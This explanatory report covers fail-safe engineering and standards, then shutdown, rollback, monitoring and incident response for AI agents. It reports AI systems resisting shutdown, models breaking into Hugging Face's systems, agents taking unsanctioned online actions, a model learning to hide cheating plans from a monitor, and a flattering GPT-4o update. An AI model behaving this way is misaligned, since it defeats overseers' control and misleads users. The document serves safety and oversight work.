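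Some systems have to keep operating for a while before they can stop. Farrell and colleagues describe a drone that inspects underground mines, where it has no satellite navigation. After a failure such as a lost signal, it has to retrace its route and land. If it cut its motors in flight, the crash could damage the mine or, at worst, cause a fire or an explosion. The drone's navigation and flight controls therefore have to keep working after the fault until it lands.

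Fail-operational design costs more and requires more evidence than fail-safe design. A lift manufacturer has to show that the brakes work, while an aircraft manufacturer has to show that the rest of the aircraft still works after each plausible fault.

Both designs depend on keeping the protection separate from the thing it protects against. Farrell and colleagues describe a safety system for a robot that inspects nuclear plants. The system runs in parallel with the control system and must be physically separate from it. If the two shared a computer, one fault could both make the robot misbehave and disable its protection.

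### How often the protection may fail

IEC 61508 sets numerical limits on the failure of safety functions. For a function that operates only on demand, such as a valve that closes when the pressure in a pipe gets too high, the standard limits the average probability that it will not work when needed. The 61508 Association's *SIL Calculations* (2024), guidance from an industry group, gives the limits for the standard's four safety integrity levels (SILs).

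| Level | Average probability of failure on demand | Factor by which the function reduces the risk |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 4 | 0.00001 to 0.0001 | 10,000 to 100,000 |
| SIL 3 | 0.0001 to 0.001 | 1,000 to 10,000 |
| SIL 2 | 0.001 to 0.01 | 100 to 1,000 |
| SIL 1 | 0.01 to 0.1 | 10 to 100 |

The calculation starts with L, the hourly rate of dangerous undetected failures, which disable the function without any automatic check detecting them. For example, a valve that has stuck open looks normal until somebody tests it or needs it to close.

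Let T be the number of hours between tests. The probability that the valve has failed is zero just after a test and rises steadily to about L × T just before the next one. The average is therefore half of that:

average probability of failure ≈ L × T / 2

If L is one in a million per hour and the operator tests the valve yearly, the result is 0.000001 × 8,760 / 2, or about 0.0044, which is within SIL 2. The valve would fail to close in about one of every 228 emergencies.

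The operator could add a second valve, so that either one can stop the flow. If the valves failed independently, the average probability that neither would work would be (L × T)² / 3, or 0.000026, which is within SIL 4. *PFD formulas in IEC 61508*, by Lundteigen and Rausand, shows that both valves are out of action for an average of T / 3, compared with T / 2 for one valve alone, which is why the formula divides by 3.

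But two valves rarely fail independently. They may come from the same faulty batch, or the same technician may fit both incorrectly. IEC 61508 uses β (beta) for the share of failures that affect both at once. Ignoring repair time and failures that automatic checks detect, the formula becomes:

((1 − β) × L × T)² / 3 + β × L × T / 2

If β is 10%, the first term is 0.00002 and the second, which covers shared causes, is 0.00044. The total is about 0.00046, and shared causes contribute 95% of it. Ignoring them would overstate the protection by a factor of about 18.

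Tests can also miss faults, and the 61508 Association points out that any fault a test can't reveal remains until someone restores the equipment to as-new condition. The table shows how much these assumptions matter when the failure rate and yearly test stay the same.

| Arrangement | Average probability of failure | Level |
|---|---|---|
| One valve, test finds every fault | 0.0044 | SIL 2 |
| One valve, test finds 85% of faults, replacement every ten years | 0.010 | SIL 1 |
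| Two valves, no shared causes | 0.000026 | SIL 4 |
| Two valves, 2% shared causes | 0.00011 | SIL 3 |
| Two valves, 10% shared causes | 0.00046 | SIL 3 |
| Two valves, 50% shared causes | 0.0022 | SIL 2 |

A third valve of the same kind would hardly help in the 10% case, unless it were unaffected by the shared causes. Buying the second valve from a different manufacturer and having a different team maintain it would probably help more.

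The 61508 Association gives the example of a system with three pressure sensors, a logic unit and two valves. The first calculation gave a risk reduction factor of 777. A more careful estimate of shared causes of failure lowered it to 717, and allowing for imperfect tests lowered it to 295. The equipment was the same throughout, so a standard that requires such a figure must also specify the assumptions behind it.

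### Why these rates are hard to establish for a learned model

The formula suits valves because they wear out at a fairly steady rate, and because a test can show that a valve is working at the start of each interval. A learned model doesn't wear out, so if it misreads an image today, it would have misread the same image on its first day. IEC 61508 classes this as a systematic failure, which has a definite cause that only a change to the design, the manufacturing process or something similar can remove. The standard deals with systematic failures mainly through rules on how engineers develop and check a system, not by calculating a failure rate.

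A model's failure rate in use depends on how often it receives inputs it can't handle. A vision system trained in California could fail more often in its first snowstorm even though the system hasn't changed, and repeating last year's test won't reveal this.

Engineers could measure the probability of failure on demand directly, without using L and T. By the rule of three, showing that a system meets the upper limit for SIL 2 would take about 300 successes in a row, and SIL 3 would take about 3,000. A simulator might run 3,000 emergencies in an afternoon, but the result is valid only if the simulated emergencies resemble real ones.

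ISO/IEC TR 5469 warns that training pulls a model towards common cases, so the model may overlook the extreme but critical cases in which a safety function has to work. A model that keeps learning also moves steadily away from the version that people tested.

Adding a second model may reduce risk less than adding a second valve, because models trained on similar data, like similarly trained probes, are likely to share mistakes. If two models shared half of their failures, the second would only halve the risk, as in the table's last row. Developers can measure the overlap on test cases, but it could be larger in situations missing from both models' training data.

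### AI in safety functions: TR 5469 and TS 22440

Engineers can avoid this problem by not relying on the model for safety. TR 5469 covers three ways of combining AI with safety functions: AI may form part of the function, a non-AI function may protect people from AI-controlled equipment, or engineers may use AI to design the function.

The second arrangement is the easiest to justify today. Suppose a learned model controls an industrial oven, and a simple thermostat cuts the power above 250°C. Engineers can calculate the thermostat's failure rate without knowing the model's. If the model overheats the oven once a year and the thermostat has a failure probability of 0.0044, the oven will overheat unchecked about once in 228 years.

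The operator still has to count how often the thermostat intervenes. IEC 61508 applies the on-demand calculation only to functions needed no more than once a year. If the model overheats the oven every week, the standard instead limits the thermostat's failures per hour. The arrangement also requires the safety limit to be set on something a simple device can measure, such as temperature. No such device can detect that a medical system has recommended the wrong drug.

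TR 5469 is a technical report, so it contains no requirements. Its planned successor, TS 22440, has three parts: requirements, guidance and examples. According to DIN, the first part covers the same three arrangements, and developers are to use it with existing functional safety standards. BSI, the British standards body, adds that the text includes general considerations on how security threats can affect safety. The valve calculation leaves out such threats, even though an attacker can make both channels fail on the same day.

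In June 2026, ISO listed all three parts as committee drafts whose comment periods had ended. Comments on ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 3* closed on 11 April. Until ISO and IEC publish the series, a developer who puts a learned model inside a safety function has no international document on functional safety and AI to conform to. The developer has only the information in TR 5469 and the older standards.

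### Controllability: TS 8200

ISO/IEC TS 8200, published in April 2024, covers how a controller, who may be a person or another system, takes charge of an AI system. This requires the AI system to show its state to the controller well enough to allow control, and to accept and carry out the controller's instructions. A system is "out of control" if it is in an unsafe state and can't receive or execute instructions, for example because it has lost its connection.

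ISO/IEC recommend that designers define states that are observable, last long enough to test, and can be reached by a known set of operations. An assessor could check these properties for a lift, which has perhaps a few dozen states. For deep learning, ISO/IEC acknowledge that designers can't determine every output in advance, so unidentified states may always exist. So it makes sense to define the safe state by something outside the model, such as "the motor has no power".

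TS 8200 also warns about side effects, because returning a system to an earlier state may not undo what it has done to its surroundings. Shutdown can also cause damage. For example, switching off a furnace full of molten glass removes one hazard but may wreck the furnace.

The document contains some requirements, including separate ones for systems that continue to learn, but ISO/IEC present it primarily as guidance. Its introduction calls for a transfer of control within "reasonable" limits of time, space, energy and complexity. An assessor can't check that, so a standard for a particular product would have to replace "reasonable" with a figure, such as two seconds for a robot arm.

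### IEEE 7009 and the missing scale

IEEE 7009-2024, which is free to read, covers the design of fail-safe mechanisms for autonomous and semi-autonomous systems of every kind. Ken Wallace, who chairs the IEEE working group, describes it as a "requirement-based framework". Its requirements concern the methods and tools organisations use to develop, implement and operate these mechanisms. Because it covers so many kinds of system, a developer still has to work out which state is safe for a particular product and how soon the product must reach it.

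The original plan was more ambitious. IEEE's *Standard for Fail-Safe Design of Autonomous and Semi-Autonomous Systems* (2017), the document that authorised the project, included procedures for measuring, testing and certifying how safely a system fails "on a scale from weak to strong", as well as instructions for improving systems that did badly. IEEE expected to finish by October 2019 but did not begin the ballot until November 2023.

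IEEE appears to have dropped the planned scale for rating how safely a system fails. The published standard, IEEE 7009, keeps the rest of the planned scope almost word for word but omits the sentence about the scale. A buyer can't use the standard to find out which of two products fails more safely, although a developer can claim to meet its requirements.

Such a scale would have been useful, but it is hard to see how one scale could rank a lift that stops against an aircraft that keeps flying. General frameworks often have this difficulty. According to *The Safety of Autonomy*, those for autonomous systems generally lack objective criteria for judging compliance. A separate scale for each type of product would be more practical. A standard for delivery drones, for example, could specify which faults to introduce and how much time to allow for landing.

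*Evolution of the IEEE P7009 Standard* (2021), written while the standard was still in development, lists three sources of failure: environmental stress, worn components, and a system's inadequate model of its surroundings. An inadequate model is the most relevant to AI and the hardest to detect, because the system may have no sign that anything is wrong.

The same working group has since begun a related project, the *Standard for Safety Management of Autonomous and Semi-Autonomous Systems*, which IEEE authorised in November 2024. It is to cover interventions when a system in operation behaves anomalously, which could help with failures that the designers did not foresee.

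### When stopping is dangerous

Driverless cars show how difficult it can be to choose a safe state. After a fault, the usual aim is to bring the car to a stable stop, which SAE International, an engineering association, calls a minimal risk condition. Whether a stop is safe depends on where the car is and what is around it.

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car run by Cruise. The Cruise car braked, hit her and stopped. It then tried to pull over and dragged her about six metres. Engineers who investigated the accident for Cruise found that the car had mistaken the collision for a side impact, and so moved out of traffic instead of staying where it was. California suspended the company's driverless permits three weeks later, and Cruise recalled the software in 950 cars.

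Pulling over is a sensible response to a minor side impact, because a stationary car in a traffic lane may cause another crash. The car was in a safe state before it moved and would have been in one at the kerb, but moving from one to the other was dangerous. A hazard analysis therefore has to cover the safe state, the route to it, and what happens if the system misjudges the situation.

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation in San Francisco cut power to about 130,000 customers and knocked out traffic lights across much of the city. Waymo's driverless cars stalled at junctions, and the company suspended its service. Waymo explained that its cars treat a dead traffic light as a four-way stop but sometimes request confirmation from a remote employee. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that day, but they sent so many requests at once that a backlog formed, and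 the waiting cars added to the congestion.

In a made-up example, 20 employees each take 30 seconds to answer a request, so together they can handle 2,400 an hour. If 3,000 requests arrive in an hour, 600 are still waiting at the end of it, and the next car to send a request has to wait 15 minutes. On an ordinary day, the same team would have plenty of time to spare.

This was a shared-cause failure. The cars all relied on the same employees, and the power cut made them need help at the same time, even though they had no common defect. Testing one car at one dark junction would not have revealed the problem. Stopping the whole fleet would not have been a good fallback either, since a few hundred stationary cars can block fire engines during an emergency.

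Stopping is even more dangerous on a freeway. A driver who takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes hard needs about 26 metres to stop from 25 miles per hour, and about 104 metres from 65. If a car stops in a freeway lane just past a bend, the driver behind it may not have enough room to stop.

A car on a freeway also has fewer chances to recover from a misjudgement. On 11 November 2026, California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways, according to Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans...* (November 2026). Several had entered a construction closure, and one had tried to get round highway patrol cars holding back traffic. Waymo said that no collisions or injuries had resulted. After the ban, it paused driverless freeway rides nationwide for the second time that year.

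A car can drive into a construction closure even when none of its parts has failed. The National Academies explain that another standard, ISO 21448, covers such risks, which arise when a system works as intended but meets a situation beyond its abilities. A good average safety record doesn't rule out these risks. Fortune reports that Waymo compared more than 270 million driverless miles with human driving and found 82% fewer injury crashes, but construction closures probably account for few of those miles.

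Waymo's pause in freeway driving was itself a form of fallback. The company removed the riskier part of its service while its cars continued to give more than half a million rides a week on city streets. It could do this because freeway driving was separate enough from the rest of the service to switch off.

A standard for driverless cars would have to specify a different response for each situation. The table gives illustrative examples.

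| Situation | Required response | Time allowed | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor fault on a city street | Park at the kerb, clear of junctions | 60 seconds | Disable each sensor in turn on a closed road |
| Any collision that may involve a person | Remain stationary until someone confirms that nobody is under or against the car | At once | Place dummies in front of, beside and under the car |
| Sensor fault on a freeway | Leave at the next exit, or stop on the hard shoulder, using the remaining sensors | 5 minutes | Disable each sensor in turn at full speed |
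| Traffic lights out across a district | Cross each junction as a four-way stop, without remote help | 30 seconds per junction | Simulate the whole fleet with the remote centre offline |

The car also has to recognise which situation it is in, which Cruise's car failed to do. ISO/IEC TS 8200 classes uncertain states as unsafe, which suggests that a car that has hit something and can't tell what it was should assume it was a person and stay where it is.

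## Fail-safe operation for language models and agents

The right safe state for a language model or agent depends mostly on what the software is allowed to do. A model that only answers questions is easier to make safe than an agent, since it can usually just decline to answer. It is harder to tell whether an agent has stopped than whether a driverless car has, because the agent may already have sent instructions to other systems or started other agents, which carry on without it.

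### Six ways to respond to a fault

Developers and operators have six main responses when a model or agent goes wrong. The table lists typical speeds, but a badly designed system may be much slower.

| Response | Typical trigger | Who decides | Speed | How it can cause harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse | A request looks harmful or falls outside the task | The model, or a classifier that screens requests | Seconds | Someone with an urgent and legitimate question gets no answer |
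| Hand over to a weaker model | A classifier flags a request | The classifier, under the developer's rules | Seconds | The weaker model makes mistakes that the main one would not |
| Pause for a person | An action exceeds a limit, such as a refund above €100 | A reviewer | Minutes to hours | Work piles up, and tired reviewers approve things unread |
| Withdraw permissions | The agent tries something outside its task | An access-control program or security staff | Seconds if automatic | Work stays half finished, and other programs that share the credentials fail too |
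| Halt | A monitor raises a severe alert or stops working | An automatic rule or a duty manager | Seconds to an hour | Services that depend on the agent stop, while instructions it has already sent continue |
| Restore an earlier version | A fault appears after an update | The developer's managers | Hours to days | Old faults return, and recent data may disappear |

A model's own refusal is the weakest of these protections, because the part that may be faulty also makes the decision. Engineers of physical systems keep a protection separate from the thing it protects against, and the same principle applies here. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) notes that researchers have seen AI systems resist shutdown, so a halt should work without the model's cooperation. For example, operators can revoke an agent's credentials, much as they would cut the power to a motor.

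The timing rule for robots also applies to agents. Eurasia Review's *How We Will Know We Have Lost Control Of AI*, an opinion article about military systems, proposes that people have control only if they can prevent, interrupt or contain an unauthorised action within the time the mission requires. If the shop's refund agent wrongly pays out €50 every ten seconds and a person takes 30 minutes to stop it, the shop loses €9,000. A total spending cap of €500 stops the payments after 100 seconds, even if nobody has noticed the fault.

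Gruetzemacher recommends automatic circuit breakers for an AI system that slips out of control by accident, and graduated escalation by the operators if it is working against them. The distinction makes sense for planning, but operators will rarely know the cause when the first alarm sounds. It seems safer to withdraw the agent's permissions automatically in both cases and have people investigate the cause afterwards.

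### An agent stopped halfway through moving a database

Suppose the shop asks an agent to move a million customer records from an old database to a new one. The agent copies 10,000 records, deletes them from the old database and starts the next batch. It will switch the website to the new database when it finishes. It has also scheduled a program to erase the old database at midnight.

Halfway through the move, a monitor detects that the agent is reading unrelated payroll files, and the duty manager halts the agent. The website still uses the old database, which now holds only half the records, so 500,000 customers can't log in. The halt has left the shop worse off than before the move began, and at midnight the scheduled program will erase the other half of the records unless somebody knows to stop it.

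None of the other responses is enough alone. A weaker model could try to finish the move, but it would first have to work out from the logs what the agent had done. Restoring last night's backup would recover every customer record but lose the day's orders. Withdrawing the agent's permissions would prevent the midnight erasure only if the scheduled program uses the same credentials. In *Broadband's AI Safety Test Must Start With a Failed Stop Command*, Tsipursky recommends credentials that expire at a set time and says every delegated task should inherit the agent's limits, a rule under which the erasure would have failed.

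The shop could have avoided most of the trouble by having the agent copy all the records without deleting any, and by keeping the old database in use until a person had checked the new one and approved the switch. If the agent had stopped at any point before then, customers would have noticed nothing. The shop would have had to pay for two copies for a while, and would have needed a way to carry over orders that arrived during the move.

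Database software can treat a batch of changes as one transaction, which takes effect completely or not at all. If the connection breaks partway through, the software undoes the unfinished transaction without the agent's help. The manager can therefore cut off a suspect agent at once instead of giving it another 20 seconds to clean up.

With this design, the shop can define a safe state that an assessor can check. In that state, every customer's record is in the database the website uses, no job the agent started is running or waiting to run, and all the agent's credentials have stopped working.

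Testers then have to choose when to stop the agent. Suppose each batch takes 20 seconds, and a stop does damage only if it comes during one particular fifth of a second. A stop at a random moment has a 1% chance of falling in that interval, so testers would need about 300 attempts to have a 95% chance of finding the fault. Stopping the agent between each step and the next would find it in a few attempts.

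Tsipursky describes one such drill, in which an employee asks an agent to make several harmless simulated changes, including a queued account update and an unsent message to a supplier, then withdraws permission halfway through. Someone then checks independently whether the queued actions stopped, the credentials no longer worked and the logs recorded the events. Homeland Security Newswire's *Organizations Need to Prove That Their AI Agents Can Shut Down* calls this a stand-down drill and adds that organisations must also run it on teams of agents. Teams are harder to stop because an agent that misses the order may restart work that the others have dropped.

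A standard could turn the drill into an outcome requirement, such as "Within 60 seconds of a stop order, no process started by the agent or its helpers shall be running, and every attempt to use their credentials shall fail." An assessor could check this with a stopwatch and the database's logs.

### The American key practices

The main American guidance on stopping agents is NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026). Its ten voluntary practices cover preparation, detection, response, recovery and reporting. They are mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents on long tasks with little human supervision, though companies that deploy such agents may use them too.

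The agencies define a control incident as significant uninstructed actions by an AI system that compromise the operator's controls. The definition extends to implicit policies and to incidents that affect nobody outside the organisation. The AI system is the source of a control incident, whereas a cybersecurity incident targets a system. Making unauthorised payments or moving machinery without permission can count as a control incident. The agencies also define a near-miss as an event that creates a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of a control incident without becoming one.

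The words "significant" and "implicit" will probably cause disputes. If the refund agent emails a customer's bank to speed up a payment, which nobody had forbidden, the shop could call it either an incident or initiative. NIST, NSA and CISA tell operators to give agents clear instructions on the scope and limits of each task, which reduces the problem. A standard could also require operators to list in advance some actions that always count as incidents, such as contacting anyone outside the company.

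#### Shutdown

NIST, NSA and CISA recommend a control policy that gives the intended response to each defined scenario, with infrastructure to enforce it automatically. They also advise operators to build mechanisms to "rapidly block, contain, or terminate" an agent's activity. According to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*, the shutdown policies should cover unintended activity, failed controls, and monitors that break down or are tampered with. Covering broken monitors makes the policies fail-safe, because an agent that nobody can observe has to stop even if it is doing nothing wrong, just as the gas hob's valve closes when the sensor goes cold.

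When an agent misbehaves, operators should automatically shut down the affected runs, pause similar agents and revoke any credentials the agent obtained, according to National Law Review. Pausing similar agents is sensible because copies of a model share its faults, but the operator has to decide which agents count as similar. A narrow definition might include only agents with the same model version and tools. A broader one would include every agent built on that model, and pausing them all might stop much of the company's work.

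#### Evidence

The evidence to preserve includes the model's weights, intermediate versions from training, the test environment, network logs, and any actions the controls rejected. Rejected actions are easy to overlook because they did no damage, but they may show what the agent was attempting. The logs should be timestamped, tamper-resistant, and complete enough to reconstruct what the agent did. They matter more than in an ordinary computer investigation because investigators may be unable to reproduce the incident. Participants in a NIST workshop pointed out that an AI system may respond differently the second time, according to ExecutiveGov.

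Shutting down an agent can destroy evidence that investigators need. NIST, NSA and CISA recommend single-use infrastructure where possible, so that operators discard each machine after one task. If the machine erases itself when the agent stops, investigators lose its memory and files. The shutdown procedure therefore has to disconnect the machine, then copy its contents before deleting it.

Investigators should also have people verify key facts, and should cross-check those facts with models from outside the agent's model family, because a model in the same family may overlook faults it shares with the agent.

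#### Restart

Before restarting, operators should rebuild the system from versions they have verified and fix or report the weaknesses that the agent exploited. They should then confirm that the monitors, logs, network restrictions and shutdown mechanisms work. National Law Review adds that they should check whether the strengthened controls would have caught the incident, for example by replaying it, and record the decision to restart and the remaining risk.

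Testers can replay the agent's recorded actions against the new controls to see whether they raise an alarm. This is easy to check, but the controls may catch only that exact sequence. Testers would learn more by also replaying variations, just as a red team should revise its attacks after a fix.

If the incident happened during training, recovery should neither reinforce the behaviour that led to it nor make future misbehaviour harder to detect. Penalising the model whenever a monitor catches it misbehaving may teach it to hide the behaviour and carry on, as OpenAI found when it penalised a model for writing about its plans to cheat.

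#### What an assessor could test

Most of the practices describe something an assessor could look for, but few include a threshold. The last column gives examples of thresholds a standard could add.

| Practice | What an assessor could test | What is undefined | Possible threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limit network access to an approved list where possible | Try to reach an address that is not on the list | When an exception is acceptable | A signed reason for every exception |
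| Give agents only the access they need | Compare permissions with the task | "Necessary" | Remove any permission that has gone unused for 30 days |
| Terminate activity rapidly | Order a stop and time it | "Rapidly" | 60 seconds, including helper agents |
| Score the severity of incidents | Check that a scale exists | The scale, which the agencies leave to future work | Levels based on money lost and outside systems affected |
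| Preserve evidence to the extent needed | Request the full record of a randomly chosen run | How much to keep, and for how long | Complete logs for 12 months |
| Check monitors before a restart | Plant violations and count the alarms | The pass mark | At least 57 of 60 caught |
| Replay the incident | Watch the replay | The number of variations | The original and 50 variations |
| Restart only when leaders accept the risk | Find the signed decision | The highest acceptable risk | A limit set before the incident |
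| Inform the public where appropriate | Compare the dates | "As early as feasible" | 30 days after detection |

The lack of reporting deadlines matters because delays can be long, as with the Australian government system that TechRadar described. But setting a single number for each practice would be difficult, because sixty seconds may be too slow for an agent that trades shares and needlessly strict for one that summarises reports.

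National Law Review predicts that the practices will become a benchmark for judging whether a company designed and used its AI reasonably, and that the definitions will appear in contracts and insurance questionnaires. If so, lawyers may argue after an accident over what "rapidly" meant. Such disputes will be easier for operators that set their own figures for it beforehand.

### Other guidance on AI incidents

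NIST's planned revision of its incident guide, SP 800-61, would cover more than training and testing. *AI Incident Management* (Raunak and Cihon, 2026), a presentation to a NIST workshop in May, separated attacks on AI systems from harm caused by misuse or malfunction. The shop's original loss of €5,000 to a hidden instruction would count as an attack, but it would have been a malfunction if the agent had paid the money unprompted.

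These categories do not quite match the October practices. Under the workshop's working definition, a malfunction counts as an AI incident only if it causes harm, but a control incident can be harmless. If an agent left its test environment and its operators caught it before it did any damage, they would have a control incident to report but no AI incident under the workshop's definition. NIST could still fix this, since the revision has not appeared yet and the road map sets no deadlines, according to MeriTalk.

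Security staff usually contain an attack by isolating the affected computer from the network, but ExecutiveGov reports that this may not be enough for an agent, which can act through many connected services. Workshop participants therefore recommended containing agents according to what they have permission to do, and paying more attention to revoking credentials. This supports treating an agent's safe state as one where it has no credentials, rather than one where its computer is disconnected. According to MeriTalk, participants also warned that agents may fail faster than people can respond, and that the prompts and records investigators need may contain sensitive information.

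Japan published its guidance earlier. Japan AISI's *Approach Book for AI Incident Response* (2026), which came out on 9 January, starts from the premise that incidents are inevitable and classifies systems by two properties. Observability is the extent to which people can monitor a system's internal state, data flows and reasons for its decisions in real time. Controllability is the degree to which they can limit the effects of its behaviour. The two properties give four combinations:

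| | Operators can control it | Operators can't control it |
|---|---|---|
| **Operators can observe it** | Rapid containment and recovery | They see the fault but can't intervene |
| **Operators can't observe it** | They can intervene but can't find the cause, so they stop too much | The most dangerous case |

The lower left combination is the most useful part of the scheme because it explains why poor records lead to unnecessary shutdowns. Suppose the shop runs 40 agents that share one account, and one makes false payments. The shop has to suspend all 40 because it can't tell which one is responsible. If each agent had its own identity, the shop could suspend only that one. Here, better observation would do more to keep the business running than a faster stop button.

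Japan AISI presents a conceptual framework and plans more detailed guides, so it would be unfair to expect it to set pass marks. It bases the need for adaptable responses partly on AI that updates itself during operation, which fits language models poorly because the weights of a commercial model usually stay fixed between releases. An agent's instructions, memory and tools change much more often, and operators can record those changes. Japan AISI also envisages using AI to judge the scope of an incident and how to limit it. A sensible condition would be to follow the American advice and cross-check those judgments with people and unrelated models.

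Saul (2026), who runs incident response for Amazon Web Services customers, suggested a more immediate step at the NIST workshop. Before an incident, organisations should draw up a decision tree showing what they can isolate without breaking their live services and the consequences of doing nothing. For the database move, drawing up this tree would have revealed the midnight erasure.

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published interim advice on agents on 20 August 2026, and formal guidance will replace it, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems*. CIR Magazine's *NCSC* reports that organisations should be able to "pull the plug" quickly on an agent that behaves unexpectedly. This may mean restricting network access and cutting the link between agents and the infrastructure that runs their models, according to Gulf News' *AI’s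 kill switch*. The agent's software often runs on a customer's own computers while a provider runs the model, so cutting the link stops the software from receiving further instructions, but payments it has already sent will still go through.

### Pausing at OpenAI after July 2026

One of the models that broke into Hugging Face's systems during OpenAI's internal tests in July 2026 was a research model that OpenAI never intended to release. OpenAI deactivated the model, encrypted it and restricted researchers' access to it (OpenAI, 2026). Keeping the model was better than deleting it, since investigators might need to examine the weights.

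OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) acknowledged that some early signals should have triggered a response sooner, and described new rules. Automated alerts now page researchers and security engineers, who are expected to pause the activity in the most severe cases unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. OpenAI is also clarifying who may stop a run and who may approve restarting it.

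The rule is fail-safe because the activity stops if the responders remain unsure. An assessor can also check the thirty-minute limit. But the thirty minutes start when the page goes out, so the total delay also depends on how quickly the monitor detects the problem, and an agent can do a great deal in half an hour. The UK's AI Security Institute had its own incident that month, when agents it was testing took unsanctioned actions on the internet in 10 of 122 runs. According to Eurasia Review, the institute ended the runs and isolated the machines within an hour of detecting unusual data transfers, and found no resulting harm.

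OpenAI eventually aims to make shutdown fully automatic for severe problems. The Next Web (2026) reports that the company told two members of Congress in September that its engineers were building this. The main objection is false alarms, but they may be tolerable when they stop only single tasks. OpenAI's monitor raised 34 serious flags for GPT-6 Astra in simulated coding work. If each flag had stopped a task, about one task in 1,600 would have stopped, a small loss even if every flag was false. One false alarm could waste far more work if it stopped a training run with thousands of agents. A reasonable compromise would be to halt the flagged agent automatically and give people 30 minutes to decide about the rest.

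### Falling back to a weaker model

Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 with safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model instead of refusing them. This makes false alarms less disruptive for users, because a student with an innocent question about viruses gets a slightly worse answer rather than none.

A cheaper false alarm also justifies a more sensitive trigger. Let p be the probability that a request is harmful, H the cost of answering a harmful request with the main model, and C the cost of intervening on an innocent one. Intervening is worthwhile if p × H is greater than (1 − p) × C, which means that:

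p > C / (C + H)

If H is 990 and the loss to an innocent user from a refusal is 10, the developer should refuse when p is above 1%. If the loss from a weaker model's answer is only 2, the developer should hand the request to that model when p is above about 0.2%. The calculation assumes that the weaker model can't help with the harmful request, so the developer has to red-team it as well as the main model.

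The handover is riskier for agents, because a weaker model that takes over in the middle of the database move may not understand the plan. A standard could require developers to test handovers at several points in long tasks and to tell the user when one happens. Without that notice, a company might rely on work from a model it did not choose.

### Restoring an earlier version

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that made it excessively flattering and agreeable. The release was complete on 25 April. OpenAI changed the model's system prompt late on 27 April as a stopgap. On 28 April, roughly three days after the release was complete, it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

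OpenAI took longer to decide on the rollback than to carry it out. It said that its pre-release tests had looked good, although some expert testers felt that something was slightly off, and that it had no specific test for flattery. A defined trigger would have helped more than a faster rollback mechanism. A standard could require developers to name in advance the measurements that would prompt a rollback, and to keep the previous version ready for a fixed period, such as 90 days.

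Restoring an old version also restores its weaknesses. If the latest update to the shop's agent included a fix for hidden instructions, going back would expose the shop to the €5,000 trick again. A rollback also doesn't undo anything the faulty version did, such as a chatbot giving bad advice that people may already have followed.

### Promises to pause

In Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, committed not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below thresholds they set themselves.

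OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025 calls for a halt to further development if a model reaches a "critical" level of dangerous ability before the company has specified adequate safeguards. It also lets OpenAI adjust its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable protection. Anthropic's first *Responsible Scaling Policy*, in 2023, promised a pause if its safeguards fell behind its models' abilities, but the February 2026 version no longer made that promise unconditionally. These exceptions are understandable, since a cautious developer that stops alone may fall behind. But making a promise depend on what competitors do makes it harder for an assessor to predict when it will apply.

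After the July incident, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning, a late stage of training, on its latest models intended for release, and used the time to strengthen and attack its own research systems. OpenAI said its largest planned training run was still on hold in late August while it looked for more evidence of alignment. The pause was costly, so it is good evidence that a developer will sometimes stop. But OpenAI did not say how much evidence it would need to resume, so outsiders can't tell whether it resumed because its models had become safer or because it could not afford to wait.

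A pause in training disturbs few people outside the company, but switching off a model already in use can disrupt its customers. In July, two members of Congress introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, which would require developers of the most powerful systems to maintain the ability to halt them. IT Brew's *Why an AI ‘kill switch’ is complicated* points out that a shutdown could disrupt critical services, and raises the question of whether the vendor or the customer should have the authority to order one. ITPro's *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’* reports a worry that a switch without clear standards for its use could cause economic harm, especially to small companies that depend on a single model.

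A kill switch for a widely used model also needs a plan for the model's customers. If a shop's agent handles 2,000 refunds a day and an employee can handle 80, the shop would need 25 people to replace the agent. It could reasonably let refunds wait a few days instead. A hospital that uses the same model to sort urgent cases could not wait, so it needs a fallback that doesn't depend on the model or its developer.

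### Released weights cannot be recalled

All of these arrangements assume that someone still controls the model. Once a developer publishes the weights, anyone can download them, run the model on their own machines, remove its safeguards and pass it on. The developer can take down the files and publish a better version, but it can't switch off the existing copies. If 10,000 people have downloaded a model and 99% of them comply with a request to delete it, 100 people still have copies and can make more.

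Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has had the power to order a provider to recall a general-purpose model or remove it from the EU market, according to The Next Web. The provider of a closed model can comply by ending access to it. An order covering an open model could stop new downloads from well-known sites and oblige companies in the EU to stop using it, but would have little effect on a criminal who already has a copy.

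Open weights do give honest users a safeguard. A company that runs its own copy can halt it without asking the developer, can keep an earlier version for as long as it likes, and will not lose service because of someone else's decision. When OpenAI contacted Hugging Face about the July incident, Hugging Face had already begun containing and reconstructing it with its own open-source models.

Developers can use fallback and rollback on closed models, but not on an open model once its weights are public, so they have to control the risk when deciding whether to release it. A standard could require the developer to offer the model through its own service for 60 days first, while it can still withdraw it, and to red-team a copy with the safeguards removed. These steps would catch some faults before release. If somebody discovers a dangerous ability afterward, the developer can only warn people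 and help them defend themselves.

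## Who checks that guidance has been followed

A rule that developers must red-team a model before publishing its weights has little effect unless someone checks that they did. The bodies that write such rules rarely check. ISO does not certify anyone, and NIST can't inspect a company that claims to follow its advice. Checking is left to the developer, the firms it hires, government institutes and, after an accident, the courts.

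### From a voluntary document to a checked claim

Conformity assessment means checking whether someone has met a standard's requirements. A developer can do it alone or bring in others. Courts and government testers may examine the same evidence for their own purposes.

| Route | Who checks | What a buyer learns | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-declaration | The developer | Which document the developer claims to follow | Nobody else has seen the evidence |
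| Outside audit | A firm or non-profit the developer invites | The auditor's opinion, if the contract allows publication | The developer chooses the auditor and the access |
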